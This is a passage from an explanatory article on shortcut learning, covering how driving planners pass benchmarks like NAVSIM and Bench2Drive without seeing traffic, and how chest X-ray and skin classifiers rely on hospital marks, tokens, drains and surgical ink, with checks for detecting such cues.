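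More recent work uses the demonstrator's gaze as evidence of what caused their actions. For GABRIL (gaze-based regularisation in imitation learning), a 2025 method, Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded where people looked while demonstrating a task and added a term to the loss that encourages the network to concentrate on the same parts of the image. They reported that GABRIL improved on plain behavioural cloning by more than the methods they compared it with did, both in Atari games and in the driving simulator CARLA.

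A driver's gaze provides information that the recorded actions lack, and it can be collected without letting an unproven policy drive. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian will usually have looked at the pedestrian, not at the brake light. But people also look at things that don't affect what they do, and they notice some things without looking straight at them. Gaze also provides no direct information about a cue that isn't in the image, such as a speed reading the network receives as a number.

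## Driving benchmarks that can be passed without seeing the traffic

Cues like the brake light can also raise scores on the public benchmarks researchers use to compare driving systems. On nuScenes, a widely used benchmark, planners that received no camera images scored about as well as planners that did. Benchmark designers responded with harder tests, but in 2026 a planner that could not see the current traffic came within three points of the original camera-based version on one of them.

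These tests evaluate end-to-end planners. An end-to-end planner is a network, or several networks trained together, that turns sensor readings into a trajectory, the path the car should follow over the next few seconds. Most planners also receive the ego status, which consists of the car's speed, acceleration and a navigation command such as "turn left". Like the dashboard light, the ego status can reveal what the driver has already started to do.

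### How a planner gets its score

Open-loop evaluation uses recorded drives. The planner receives the sensor readings from one moment of a recording and predicts a trajectory, and a program measures how far this lies from the path that the human driver took. If *p̂*<sub>t</sub> is the predicted position at time *t* and *p*<sub>t</sub> the recorded one, the usual score is the average distance between them, often over the points at one, two and three seconds:

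$$\text{L2 error}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat p_t-p_t\rVert$$

In open-loop evaluation, the predictions never move the car, so the planner's mistakes don't affect the images it receives next. In closed-loop evaluation, a simulator moves the car according to the plan and produces the next images from the car's new position.

The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu et al., 2026) describes the trade-off between open-loop and closed-loop tests. Open-loop tests are easy to run on large datasets and to reproduce, but they cannot measure whether a planner recovers from its own mistakes, and they may reward reliance on the ego status. Closed-loop tests measure recovery, but they need more computing power, their results can vary between runs, and the simulated world differs from the real one.

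Averaging also hides rare mistakes. Suppose a pedestrian steps out and the driver brakes at 6 m/s² during the last of the three seconds. A planner that predicts constant speed has no error at one and two seconds and is 3 metres off at three, so its average error is 1 metre. If this happens in one of every hundred recorded moments, missing every such pedestrian adds only 0.01 metres to the planner's overall error.

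Open-loop error can miss large differences in driving too. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) varied how much detail a planner received from its internal overhead map of the scene. Reducing the map from 10,000 cells to 375 coarser patches hardly changed the open-loop error (from 1.45 to 1.43 metres) but raised the closed-loop driving score from 66.9 to 82.6. They suspect that the planner with the detailed map was relying on memorised landmarks. Consistent with this, hiding the left and right edges of the map from that planner after training raised its driving score to 71.8, while its open-loop error stayed at 1.45 metres.

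### Matching the cameras on nuScenes

nuScenes is a public collection of recorded drives that became a standard open-loop benchmark for camera-based planners. In 2023, Zhai and colleagues tested a small network on it called AD-MLP, which received the ego status and the car's recent path but no images. Its scores were competitive with those of camera-based planners.

In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2024), Li and colleagues left out the recent path, and their Ego-MLP still achieved high scores, even though motion history helps a lot in predicting what a driver will do next. They also checked whether the planned trajectories stayed on the road and found failures that the L2 error did not reveal.

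Much of the explanation is that most of the data is easy to predict. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (Tang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 75% of nuScenes is simple straight driving. A car travelling at 10 m/s on a straight road will usually be about 30 metres further along three seconds later. If the driver is already braking or about to turn, the acceleration and the navigation command also help predict the car's path.

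More varied data can make open-loop evaluation harder for a network that cannot see the traffic, such as AD-MLP. For *DriveE2E*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to recreate 800 real traffic scenes from 15 Beijing intersections. AD-MLP's average open-loop error was 8.36 metres, compared with 0.89 metres for VAD, a camera-based planner.

This comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the data, though. AD-MLP was already 4.98 metres off after one second. A car would have to brake or accelerate at about 10 m/s², roughly as hard as an ordinary car can brake, to end up that far from where constant speed would have taken it. The network apparently had not learned to use even the car's own motion well.

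The varied scenes did not make open-loop error a reliable way to rank planners either. VAD had a lower error than UniAD, another camera-based planner, whose error was 1.08 metres. But in closed-loop tests VAD completed only 35% of the scenes, while UniAD completed 47%.

### What NAVSIM and Bench2Drive changed

NAVSIM's designers filtered out scenes that a car could handle by simply keeping its velocity constant. They also replaced the L2 error with a short simulation. The planner receives the sensor readings from one real moment and commits to a four-second trajectory. The simulator then moves the car along it while the other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car does. The score for each scene has the form

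$$\text{PDMS}=\text{NC}\times\text{DAC}\times\text{weighted average of }(\text{TTC},\ \text{EP},\ \text{C})$$

NC stands for causing no collision, DAC for staying in the drivable area, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision, EP for progress and C for comfort. NC and DAC multiply the other terms, so a comfortable ride cannot make up for causing a collision.

On this test, a simple ego-status network scores 66.4 out of 100, while the best camera-based planners score above 93. NAVSIM's designers took a similar result of their own as evidence that ego status was still useful but no longer competitive with sensors. NAVSIMv2 lets the surrounding traffic react and tests the planner again on artificial images from positions it might have reached.

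Bench2Drive runs fully in closed loop in the driving simulator CARLA, so the planner receives new sensor readings after every planning step. Its 220 routes cover 44 kinds of interaction, such as another car cutting in. AD-MLP completed none of the routes successfully.

### Replacing the cameras with memories

Ego-status networks score poorly on NAVSIM, so a planner needs more than ego status to do well on it. The missing information need not be about traffic, because a camera also shows lanes, kerbs and crossings, which stay the same from day to day. To separate information about traffic from information about these fixed features, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026), in *Driving on Memory*, gave a planner views of the same place from a different time.

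Löwens and colleagues started from DrivoR, one of the strongest camera-based planners on NAVSIM. DrivoR first condenses the camera images from a single moment into 64 lists of numbers. It then uses these and the ego status to propose 64 trajectories, scores each one and picks the best. They ran the first step on the recorded training drives and stored the results with the car's position and heading.

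Their version, MemoryDrivoR, receives no images of the scene in which it is tested. It retrieves up to ten stored views from within 20 metres of the car, at most one from each earlier drive. A small added network combines each view with its position relative to the car and compresses it from 64 lists to 8. The researchers trained this network while fine-tuning the planner to work from memories.

The stored views do contain traffic, but from another time, usually several weeks earlier or later. Compression also removes some of it. Löwens and colleagues tested this by training separate networks to reconstruct the surroundings from the memories. Compression lowered average precision for road users from 10.9 to 7.9 but hardly changed it for map features (49.7 to 49.1). The memories can still indicate how busy a place tends to be.

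On NAVSIMv1, the planners compare as follows. The last four columns are scores out of 100.

| Planner | Information | No at-fault collision | On drivable area | Progress | PDMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant velocity | Current velocity | 68.0 | 57.8 | 19.4 | 20.7 |
| Simple network | Ego status | 93.1 | 78.3 | 63.2 | 66.4 |
| DrivoR | Ego status | 96.1 | 85.6 | 62.8 | 72.9 |
| DrivoR | Ego status and detailed map | 97.9 | 96.3 | 79.2 | 86.6 |
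| MemoryDrivoR | Ego status and memories | 98.3 | 98.5 | 86.0 | 91.1 |
| DrivoR | Ego status and cameras | 99.0 | 98.9 | 90.0 | 93.7 |

Removing DrivoR's cameras lowers its score by 20.8 points, and the memories restore 18.2 of them. Even with a single stored view, MemoryDrivoR scores 89.8, higher than several published camera-based planners, including UniAD (83.4) and DiffusionDrive (88.0). On NAVSIMv2 the scores are 45.0 with memories, 46.7 with cameras and 28.3 with ego status alone.

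### How the score survives

Memory can explain how the planner keeps the car on the road. The collision score is harder to explain, because a planner that cannot see other cars should hit more of them.

MemoryDrivoR can pass partly because the human driver could see the traffic. Löwens and colleagues looked at scenes in which it stopped at a red light or before a crossing, and in most of them the ego status already contained a braking signal, because the driver had seen the reason to stop and begun to slow down before the test started. The memory indicates that there is a crossing ahead, and the planner continues braking. The ego status alone is often enough to avoid a car in front, since the version without memories does about as well in those scenes.

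This information is especially useful because the test lasts only four seconds. A car travelling at 10 m/s and braking at 3 m/s² stops after 3.3 seconds, so a planner that merely continues the driver's braking will stop the car before the test ends. It never has to detect a new hazard later or determine when to set off again.

MemoryDrivoR also drives more cautiously than DrivoR, especially where traffic is usually dense. A slower car meets fewer other road users in four seconds. This caution reduces MemoryDrivoR's progress, the only part of its score that is substantially lower than DrivoR's (86.0 against 90.0).

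Löwens and colleagues also sorted the NAVSIMv1 scenes by the kind of interaction they contained. The largest gap between DrivoR and MemoryDrivoR was only 2.7 points, in scenes with a vehicle ahead. In scenes with merging vehicles, MemoryDrivoR scored 0.8 points higher. Seeing the current traffic did not clearly raise the score in any of these groups.

### Where memory is not enough

The same comparison on other benchmarks gives different results. The three RealEngine tests use PDMS, the same score as NAVSIMv1. Bench2Drive and HUGSIM-nuScenes each have their own scoring system, so scores are not comparable across benchmarks.

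| Test | Cameras | Memories | Ego status alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealEngine, open loop | 86.6 | 87.1 | 65.6 |
| RealEngine, closed loop | 88.2 | 72.3 | 55.1 |
| RealEngine, inserted road users | 53.8 | 28.1 | 39.2 |
| Bench2Drive, driving score | 61.0 | 34.7 | 11.6 |
| HUGSIM-nuScenes | 36.4 | 32.2 | 29.1 |

RealEngine, a simulator with photorealistic images, provides the cleanest comparison because its open-loop and basic closed-loop tests use the same 14 NAVSIM scenes and the same short horizon. MemoryDrivoR scores slightly higher than DrivoR in the open-loop test but 15.9 points lower in the closed-loop test. As in the brake-light problem, the ego status after the first step reflects the planner's own driving and no longer contains the human driver's reactions to the traffic.

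RealEngine's safety tests add road users who were not in the original recording, so neither the memories nor the recorded driver's behaviour contains any sign of them. On these tests, MemoryDrivoR scores little more than half as much as DrivoR, and less than the 36.3 of a car that keeps its velocity constant. There are only 21 of these tests, though, so the difference from the constant-velocity car could easily be chance.

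On Bench2Drive, a larger test, MemoryDrivoR completed 9.5% of its routes successfully, against 30.5% for DrivoR. Every route starts with the car standing still, so the initial ego status gives no information about what to do. The gap in driving score was especially large on routes with pedestrians and cyclists (28.2 for MemoryDrivoR, 64.5 for DrivoR). MemoryDrivoR did complete all five routes on which another vehicle joins a motorway ahead of it, by always slowing down before the junction.

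On Bench2Drive, the planners without cameras often stayed parked at first, so Löwens and colleagues made them select trajectories by predicted progress alone, which raised MemoryDrivoR's score from 26.6 to 34.7. DrivoR, which they had to adapt to this benchmark themselves, scores well below the strongest camera-based planners there, such as SimLingo at 85.9. The 26-point gap between DrivoR and MemoryDrivoR therefore understates how far driving from memory falls short of the best results.

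Closed-loop testing does not always reveal the problem. On HUGSIM-nuScenes, another photorealistic simulator, MemoryDrivoR drove for up to 56 seconds and scored within about four points of DrivoR. The simulator's 87 scenarios come from only 12 routes, most of them straight. Löwens and colleagues therefore recommend that future benchmarks use closed-loop driving over longer routes and add road users that the planner has to react to.

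### What camera-based planners use

MemoryDrivoR scored 91.1 on NAVSIM without seeing the traffic, so a score that high is not evidence that a planner responds to traffic. The result does not show that DrivoR ignores what its cameras show. Löwens and colleagues limit their conclusion to the benchmark and warn against taking it as a sign that cameras matter less on real roads.

Their RealEngine results suggest the opposite about DrivoR. They tested the NAVSIM-trained planners there without further training, and DrivoR did much better than MemoryDrivoR when new road users appeared. DrivoR had probably learned to respond to traffic to some extent, although its NAVSIM score barely reflected this. It still did not respond well enough, as its score fell from 88.2 in the ordinary closed-loop test to 53.8 in the safety tests.

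Another possibility is that camera-based planners rely on memorised locations, since the training and test drives overlap geographically. Löwens and colleagues checked this by removing Pittsburgh from the training data of the camera-based DrivoR and testing it only on Pittsburgh scenes. Its NAVSIMv2 score was 42.7, compared with 39.0 when the training data included the city. Removing two of the simulated towns from Bench2Drive's training data also caused no drop (61.2 against 61.0). Memorised locations are therefore unlikely to be the main source of DrivoR's scores. But the cameras still show the road layout in a new city, and on NAVSIM that layout and the ego status are nearly enough for a planner to score well.

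The audit requires several drives through the same places and accurate positions for all of them, so it can't be used on benchmarks that don't publish positions, such as Waymo's WOD-E2E. With position errors typical of consumer equipment, MemoryDrivoR's NAVSIMv1 score fell to 86.9. Löwens and colleagues also note that a better memory system might score higher than 91.1 without seeing the traffic.

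Finding out what a particular planner uses requires changing its inputs. Tang and colleagues set VAD's speed input to zero and left the images unchanged. VAD's average error on nuScenes rose from 0.61 to 5.54 metres, its NAVSIM score fell from 81.2 to 51.5 and its Bench2Drive driving score fell from 44.4 to 14.6. VAD clearly depends on its speed input, but a good planner should also take speed into account, so the test does not show how much of this dependence is a shortcut. It does show that VAD failed to use its images to correct the false speed, although it received two seconds of them.

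*CADET*, a 2026 proposal by Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) at the carmaker Geely's research institute, makes similar changes to individual road users. Many planners represent each detected car or pedestrian as a separate list of numbers. CADET removes one of these at a time and measures how far the planned trajectory moves, which gives that road user's influence *I*, scaled so that the largest in the scene is 1. It then estimates from position, speed and type how plausible it is that the road user could physically affect the car, a number *ρ* between 0 and 1. Leaving out an optional term for how much the influence varies between environments, the score for suspicious reliance is

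$$\text{PCR}=I\,(1-\rho)$$

An influential car directly ahead gets a low score because its *ρ* is high, while an equally influential object well off the road gets a high score. CADET never flags a road user whose *ρ* is above a set threshold.

Guo and colleagues first tried this on artificial scenes with a simple planner they had built to brake for mailboxes and, in sunny weather, for billboards. About 95% of the objects CADET flagged were planted shortcuts, and it found 89% of the planted shortcuts. Flagging by influence alone found slightly more (92%), but only about a third of its flags were correct, because real hazards also influence the planner.

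They then audited SparseDrive, a published camera-based planner, on 81 moments from nuScenes. Road users that could physically matter had on average 9.5 times as much influence on the plan as those that could not. Guo and colleagues also report that the most influential irrelevant road user in each scene moved the plan about as much as an average relevant one (0.048 against 0.046). This comparison makes irrelevant road users look more influential than they typically are, because it sets the largest of roughly 40 values in each scene against an average.

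Removing the flagged road users raised SparseDrive's L2 error only from 0.89 to 0.96 metres. Guo and colleagues take this as proof that L2 error cannot detect spurious reliance, but the planned trajectories also stayed close to the originals, so the error was never likely to change much. Holtz and colleagues' planners are better evidence, because their driving scores differed by almost 16 points at nearly equal open-loop error.

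The audit also depends on how it defines relevance. CADET treats a road user as irrelevant if it is unlikely to get in the car's way, but such road users can still provide useful information. For example, a line of stationary cars in the next lane may pose no danger but can be the first sign of a red light.

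## Medical image classifiers that relied on marks left by the hospital

A chest X-ray carries traces of the machine that took it, the technician who positioned the patient and the software that stored the file. These traces differ between hospitals, and so does the share of patients who are ill. A classifier trained on X-rays from several hospitals can therefore raise its score by identifying which hospital an X-ray came from.

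### Sorting films by hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) studied 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Based on labels taken from radiologists' reports, the rate of pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 1.0% in a network of hospitals in Indiana.

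Zech and colleagues give two likely reasons for the high rate at Mount Sinai. Most of its films came from portable machines, which staff bring to inpatients who are too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The software that turned Mount Sinai's reports into labels was also more liberal, counting a film as positive even when the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility, so some of the difference comes from the labelling rather than the patients.

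The researchers trained a standard image network, DenseNet-121, on the combined films from Mount Sinai and the NIH. They measured its performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen film with the disease above a randomly chosen film without it. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Test films | AUC |
|---|---|
| Held-out films from Mount Sinai and the NIH, mixed | 0.931 |
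| Mount Sinai only | 0.805 |
| NIH only | 0.733 |
| Indiana | 0.815 |

It looks odd that the model did better on the mixture than on either hospital alone. The explanation is that AUC compares pairs of films, and most pairs in the mixture come from two different hospitals. The mixed test set had 8,388 films from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from the NIH. Applying each hospital's overall pneumonia rate to those numbers gives approximately these pairs:

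| Film with pneumonia | Film without pneumonia | Share of pairs | Ranking by hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | NIH | 73.1% | Always right |
| Mount Sinai | Mount Sinai | 18.5% | Right half the time |
| NIH | NIH | 6.7% | Right half the time |
| NIH | Mount Sinai | 1.7% | Always wrong |

A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai film above every NIH film, without looking at the lungs, would therefore score

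$$0.731+\tfrac12\,(0.185+0.067)\approx 0.857$$

Zech and colleagues ran this rule on the real test set and got 0.861. The odds of pneumonia are about 43 times as high for a film from Mount Sinai as for one from the NIH, so a model can lower its average loss a great deal during training by using the film's source.

The network's AUC within each hospital gives the share of same-hospital pairs it ranked correctly. Pairs from different hospitals must account for the rest of its overall AUC of 0.931, which means it ranked at least about 98% of the pairs in the table's first row correctly.

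The mixed network was probably at least as good at detecting pneumonia as networks trained on one hospital's films, even though its AUC dropped from 0.931 to 0.815 at Indiana. The single-hospital networks had AUCs there of only 0.725 (trained on the NIH) and 0.756 (trained on Mount Sinai). The drop therefore doesn't show that mixing the hospitals made the network worse, because the 0.931 was misleading. Indiana had only 39 films with pneumonia, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.815 runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

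### Recognising the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained another network to test how easily a film's hospital system could be identified. It correctly classified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH films, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai films and 737 of 771 Indiana films.

One obvious cue was a small metal token that technicians place at the edge of the film to mark the patient's left or right side. Erasing the token would not have solved the problem. Zech and colleagues divided 100 NIH films into 49 regions each and found that, on average, the network's evidence from about 36 of these regions was enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The regions are not fully separate, because the value for each one also depends on nearby pixels, but the cue was clearly spread over much of the image. The researchers suspect that it came from small differences in how hospitals take, process and compress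 their films.

This test shows that the films contain information that identifies the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used it, because a different network, with a different task, identified the hospital. To test whether the pneumonia network used it, the researchers drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals while keeping the overall rate at 5%. The third column below is calculated from the rates in the same way as the 0.857 above.

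| Rate at Mount Sinai | Rate at the NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal at the two hospitals, knowing which hospital an image came from did not help predict pneumonia, and the network did about equally well on internal and external test images. As the rates moved apart, the internal AUC rose, whichever hospital had more cases. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital an image came from, because the researchers had changed little else. The evidence that this made the networks worse at Indiana is weaker. All four networks trained with unequal rates scored lower there than the balanced one, but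 there were so few cases that the confidence intervals overlap widely.

### COVID-19 films from one place and healthy films from another

In 2020, many research groups trained networks to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. They often took the positive X-rays from one collection and the negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector. They took the COVID-19 films from a collection of 408 images, gathered largely from figures in scientific papers and from websites, and the negative films from the NIH's collection of 112,120. They also made a second dataset that looked safer because all its films came from the Valencia region of Spain, though the positive and negative films still came from separate collections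 made at different times.

Each network had an AUC of at least 0.99 on held-out films from the dataset it was trained on. When DeGrave and colleagues tested each network on the other dataset, the AUCs fell to 0.70 and 0.76, a loss of about half the performance above chance.

The researchers considered other explanations for the drop. Simpler networks did no better on the outside films, so the number of weights did not explain it. The label also meant different things, since films in published papers tend to show obvious disease, while a patient with a positive swab may have normal-looking lungs. But the gap remained when they counted a Valencia film as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

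#### Heat maps

To find the cues, DeGrave and colleagues first made heat maps, pictures that mark the parts of a film that mattered to the output. Their method, Expected Gradients, blends a reference film *x*′ gradually into the film *x* and adds up how strongly the output *f* responds to each pixel *i* along the way. It averages the result over many references and blends *α*:

$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

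Some of the maps highlighted the lungs. Others highlighted the left-or-right tokens, arrows drawn on a film for publication, the corners of the image, or the diaphragm, none of which radiologists routinely use to look for COVID-19.

#### Generated image pairs

A heat map shows where a cue is but not which feature there matters. DeGrave and colleagues therefore trained two networks to convert films, one from negative to positive and the other from positive to negative. They trained two more networks to distinguish converted films from real ones, and trained the converters until this was difficult. Another term in the loss penalised differences between the original film and the result of converting it and then converting it back, which discouraged unnecessary changes.

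Comparing a film with its converted version shows what distinguishes the two groups. The converters changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of disease. They also frequently added or removed tokens and written annotations, and they changed the brightness of the image borders. DeGrave told Physics World, in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, that the converted films typically fooled the original detectors.

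That result shows that the detectors relied on something the converters changed, but each conversion altered many things at once. The converters also learned from the films without access to the detectors, so some of their changes may not have affected the detectors.

#### Swapping the tokens

DeGrave and colleagues then edited single features by hand. In one example, they swapped the tokens of a COVID-19 film and a negative film. The detector's log-odds of COVID-19 for the negative film rose from −13.86 to −0.01, a rise in probability from about one in a million to nearly 50%. The positive film's log-odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, so the detector still rated COVID-19 as very likely. As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and nearly all of these swaps changed the output less.

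They also moved the shoulders in a negative film up to the top corners, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 films. This raised the log-odds by about 6.5, but the film's probability was still below 1%. Editing gives better evidence about a particular cue than the heat maps or the converted films, but the researchers needed those to know what to edit.

#### What an outside test can miss

An outside test reveals a cue only if it stops working there. The difference in patients' positioning was similar in DeGrave and colleagues' two datasets, so a detector could use it in both. On films from outside sources, networks could also recognise a patient's sex and whether the X-rays had passed from front to back or back to front. If COVID-19 patients are more often men in both places, a detector that relies on sex will pass the outside test.

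DeGrave and colleagues conclude that less than half of their detectors' performance came from signs of disease. That follows if some of the AUC that remained on outside films came from cues like positioning. Their shoulder experiment makes this likely, but they didn't measure how much of the remaining AUC came from such cues.

### Cues inside the lungs

Tokens and arrows lie outside the lungs, so cropping a film to the lungs would remove them. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023), Zhang, Griner and colleagues studied contrast and sharpness, which differ between machines and affect the whole film, including the lungs.

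One method can find such a cue in a dataset before anyone trains a disease detector on it. Researchers randomly divided 46,894 normal chest X-rays into two halves and changed the contrast of one half or, in another version, its sharpness. They then trained a network to tell the halves apart. It could only learn the property they had changed, because none of the X-rays showed disease. When they applied this network to COVID-19 datasets, if it could separate the positive X-rays from the negative ones, the two groups had to differ in contrast or sharpness.

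Before using these networks, Zhang and colleagues checked them on films from Henry Ford Health, a Michigan hospital system, with positive and negative films taken from the same hospitals in the same months. The networks scored close to 0.5 on these films, and 1.00 after the researchers changed the contrast or sharpness of one group.

On COVIDx, a widely used public dataset, the sharpness network then scored 0.84 and the contrast network 0.81. On three datasets that medical institutions had put together, the scores were between 0.45 and 0.56. The effect on disease detectors was large:

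| Detector trained on | Held-out films | Three outside datasets |
|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.57 to 0.61 |
| Henry Ford Health | 0.78 | 0.75 to 0.79 |

As in the 80/95 example, the model with the higher held-out score did worse elsewhere. Contrast and sharpness may explain only part of the COVIDx detector's failure, since the dataset could contain other cues. But the Henry Ford detector shows that careful data collection can work. DeGrave and Janizek similarly told Physics World that each institution in a study should supply both positive and negative films.

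### Chest drains and pen marks

Treatment can also leave cues in an image. In a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, air gets between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors often insert a tube to let it out. An X-ray that shows one of these chest drains usually comes from a patient whom a doctor has already diagnosed.

In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner and colleagues trained a network on the NIH chest X-rays, then split the test set by whether patients with a collapsed lung had a drain. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for those without.

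This subgroup analysis requires somebody to look at the films and record which ones show drains. It is weaker evidence than a test on edited films, because patients with drains may differ in other ways, such as in the size of the collapse. But it does show how well the network performs on untreated patients, who need it most. Zech and colleagues had already warned that a network that looks for drains could miss these patients in an emergency department. They also pointed out that such a network might do well at other hospitals, since doctors everywhere treat the condition with drains. Testing it on ordinary films from another hospital could therefore fail to reveal that it relies on them.

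Winkler and colleagues (*JAMA Dermatology*, 2019) examined a similar cue in photographs of skin. Doctors often draw on the skin beside a suspicious mole before removing it, so the ink can predict the label "melanoma". The researchers tested a commercial melanoma classifier on images of the same lesions with and without violet surgical ink. Of 107 harmless moles, the classifier misclassified 17 as melanoma without the ink and 58 with it. Its specificity, the share of harmless moles it classified correctly, fell from 84.1% to 45.8%.

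Because the mole was the same in both images, the ink is the only plausible cause of the difference. When the researchers cropped the marked images to the mole, false alarms fell to three. That is fewer than for the unmarked images, so something else in the surrounding skin may also have misled the classifier.

### Covering the part that matters

All of these cues were fairly easy to name once somebody suspected them. In *Mask of Truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2025) tried a check that doesn't require suspecting a particular cue first. They covered the part of an image that a doctor would use and measured how well a network could still make the diagnosis.

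They used 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, the Spanish collection that supplied DeGrave and colleagues' negative Valencia films, and looked at five conditions. They trained separate networks on whole films, films with the lungs covered and films showing only the lungs. The covered area either followed the outline of the lungs or was a rectangle around them, which also hid their shape.

When the rectangle covered the lungs in both training and testing, the AUC was still 0.74 for pneumonia and at least 0.85 for effusion (fluid around the lungs). A simple model given only the patient's birth year and sex and the direction of the X-rays scored 0.60 and 0.72, respectively. The networks must therefore have used information in the edges of the films beyond those three facts.

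For all five conditions, networks trained on whole films did better on films without lungs than on films with only the lungs. For effusion, pneumonia and atelectasis (a partial collapse of the lung), some scores on the lungs alone were close to or below chance.

Not all of this is evidence of spurious cues. A mask that closely follows the lung outline can leave effusion visible, because effusion collects at the edge of the lungs, and it leaves most of the heart visible too. A film with a blacked-out area is also unlike anything the network saw in training, which can lower the network's score for reasons unrelated to shortcuts. Training networks on covered films avoids that last problem, but it shows only what a network can learn from the edges when it has nothing else, not how much a network trained on whole films relies on them.

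Sourget and colleagues ran the same test on 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors use such photographs to diagnose glaucoma from the optic disc, the spot where the nerve leaves the eye.

| What the network saw in training and testing | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.68 |
| Everything except the disc | 0.58 |
| Everything except a rectangle around the disc | 0.44 |
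| Only the disc | 0.78 |
| Only a rectangle around the disc | 0.64 |

Here the diagnosis did depend on the disc, as it should, but the disc's size was another possible cue. Size alone does not indicate glaucoma, and doctors instead compare the disc with the hollow at its centre. When the researchers slightly enlarged the visible area in only one of the two groups of photographs, the AUC of the network trained on discs rose to 1.0, so it was evidently sensitive to size. A mask that follows the disc's outline reveals its size, which may be why this network did better than the one that saw a rectangle. Covering the surroundings would not have exposed this cue, because the cue is in the disc itself.

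### Measuring sensitivity to framing

Two papers from 2026 quantify this concern. One of them, *Adversarial CAM Guidance for Chest X-Ray Classification* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026), defines framing sensitivity as the tendency of a prediction to change when the surroundings of the evidence change but the evidence does not. Winkler and colleagues' ink test fits this definition.

One measure they propose, however, adds up how much of a heat map lies outside the lungs. A second, which they call augmentation inconsistency, is how often the predicted label changes when they rotate the film. They also train the network to produce heat maps that resemble an outline of the lungs.

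A network could get a perfect score for framing, with a heat map that stays inside the lungs, and still rely on cues to which hospital the film came from. The contrast and sharpness that Zhang and colleagues discuss affect the lungs as much as the edges, and most regions of an NIH film were enough to identify the hospital.

The follow-up, *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026), partly fills this gap by altering the lungs in the images directly. It blurs them, shuffles them in 16 tiles or halves their brightness, then checks whether one of these changes affects the model's output much more than the others. When these checks were built into training, DenseNet-121's F1 score rose from 0.899 to 0.931. F1 combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct.

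That improvement is hard to interpret. The training and test films came from the same public collection, which combines several sources, so the test did not involve a new hospital. Batchuluun and colleagues also describe making rotated, flipped and blurred copies of films in the smaller classes before dividing the data. This increased the viral pneumonia class from 1,345 films to 5,000, and meant that copies of the same film could be in both the training and test sets.

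### Which check finds which cue

Held-out films from the same sources would have missed every cue in this table.

| Cue | Checks that found it | Other checks likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital of origin | Scoring each hospital separately, changing the disease rates, an outside hospital | Erasing the metal token |
| Tokens and annotations | Heat maps, converted films, swapping tokens | An outside hospital that uses the same tokens for its sick patients |
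| Patient's position | Heat maps, moving the shoulders | An outside dataset with the same difference in position |
| Contrast and sharpness | Networks trained to detect them | Cropping to the lungs, measuring heat maps outside the lungs |
| Chest drains | Splitting the test set | An outside hospital where most patients already have drains |
| Surgical ink | The same moles with and without ink | An outside clinic that also marks suspicious moles |

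The checks that need the least prior knowledge also give the least specific results. Testing on images from an outside hospital can show that something is wrong but not what, and covering the lungs narrows the problem down only to a region of the image. Splitting the test set or editing a film can identify the cue, but only after somebody has thought of it, which is a serious limit for cues that no clinician can see.

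Software can search for some cues automatically. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026), in *SHORTKIT-ML*, combined 13 methods that examine the lists of numbers a network computes from each image. On artificial data that contained no shortcut, three of the methods reported one every time. The false alarms disappeared when at least 7 of the 12 methods that suited this data had to agree. On real chest X-rays, between 6 and 8 of the 13 methods detected the patient's sex in each of seven networks, but when the three unreliable methods were excluded, only 3 to 5 of the remaining 10 did. The methods also need a list of attributes to check, such as sex, age or race, and most of them show only that a network has encoded an attribute, not that its diagnosis depends on it.

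### If the model never leaves the hospital

A hospital that trains a model for its own patients could argue that the model's reliance on hospital marks does not matter. Pneumonia is more common among Mount Sinai's X-rays, a doctor there would take that into account, and the hospital will never use the model on X-rays from Indiana.

The reply is right about the disease rate, but the rate doesn't help distinguish one Mount Sinai patient from another, because every film there has the same hospital cue. On Mount Sinai's films, the network trained on both hospitals scored 0.805, and the network trained on Mount Sinai alone scored 0.802. The cue matters for the stated probability of pneumonia, but the hospital can account for it separately using Bayes' rule, multiplying its own odds of pneumonia by the strength of the evidence in the film.

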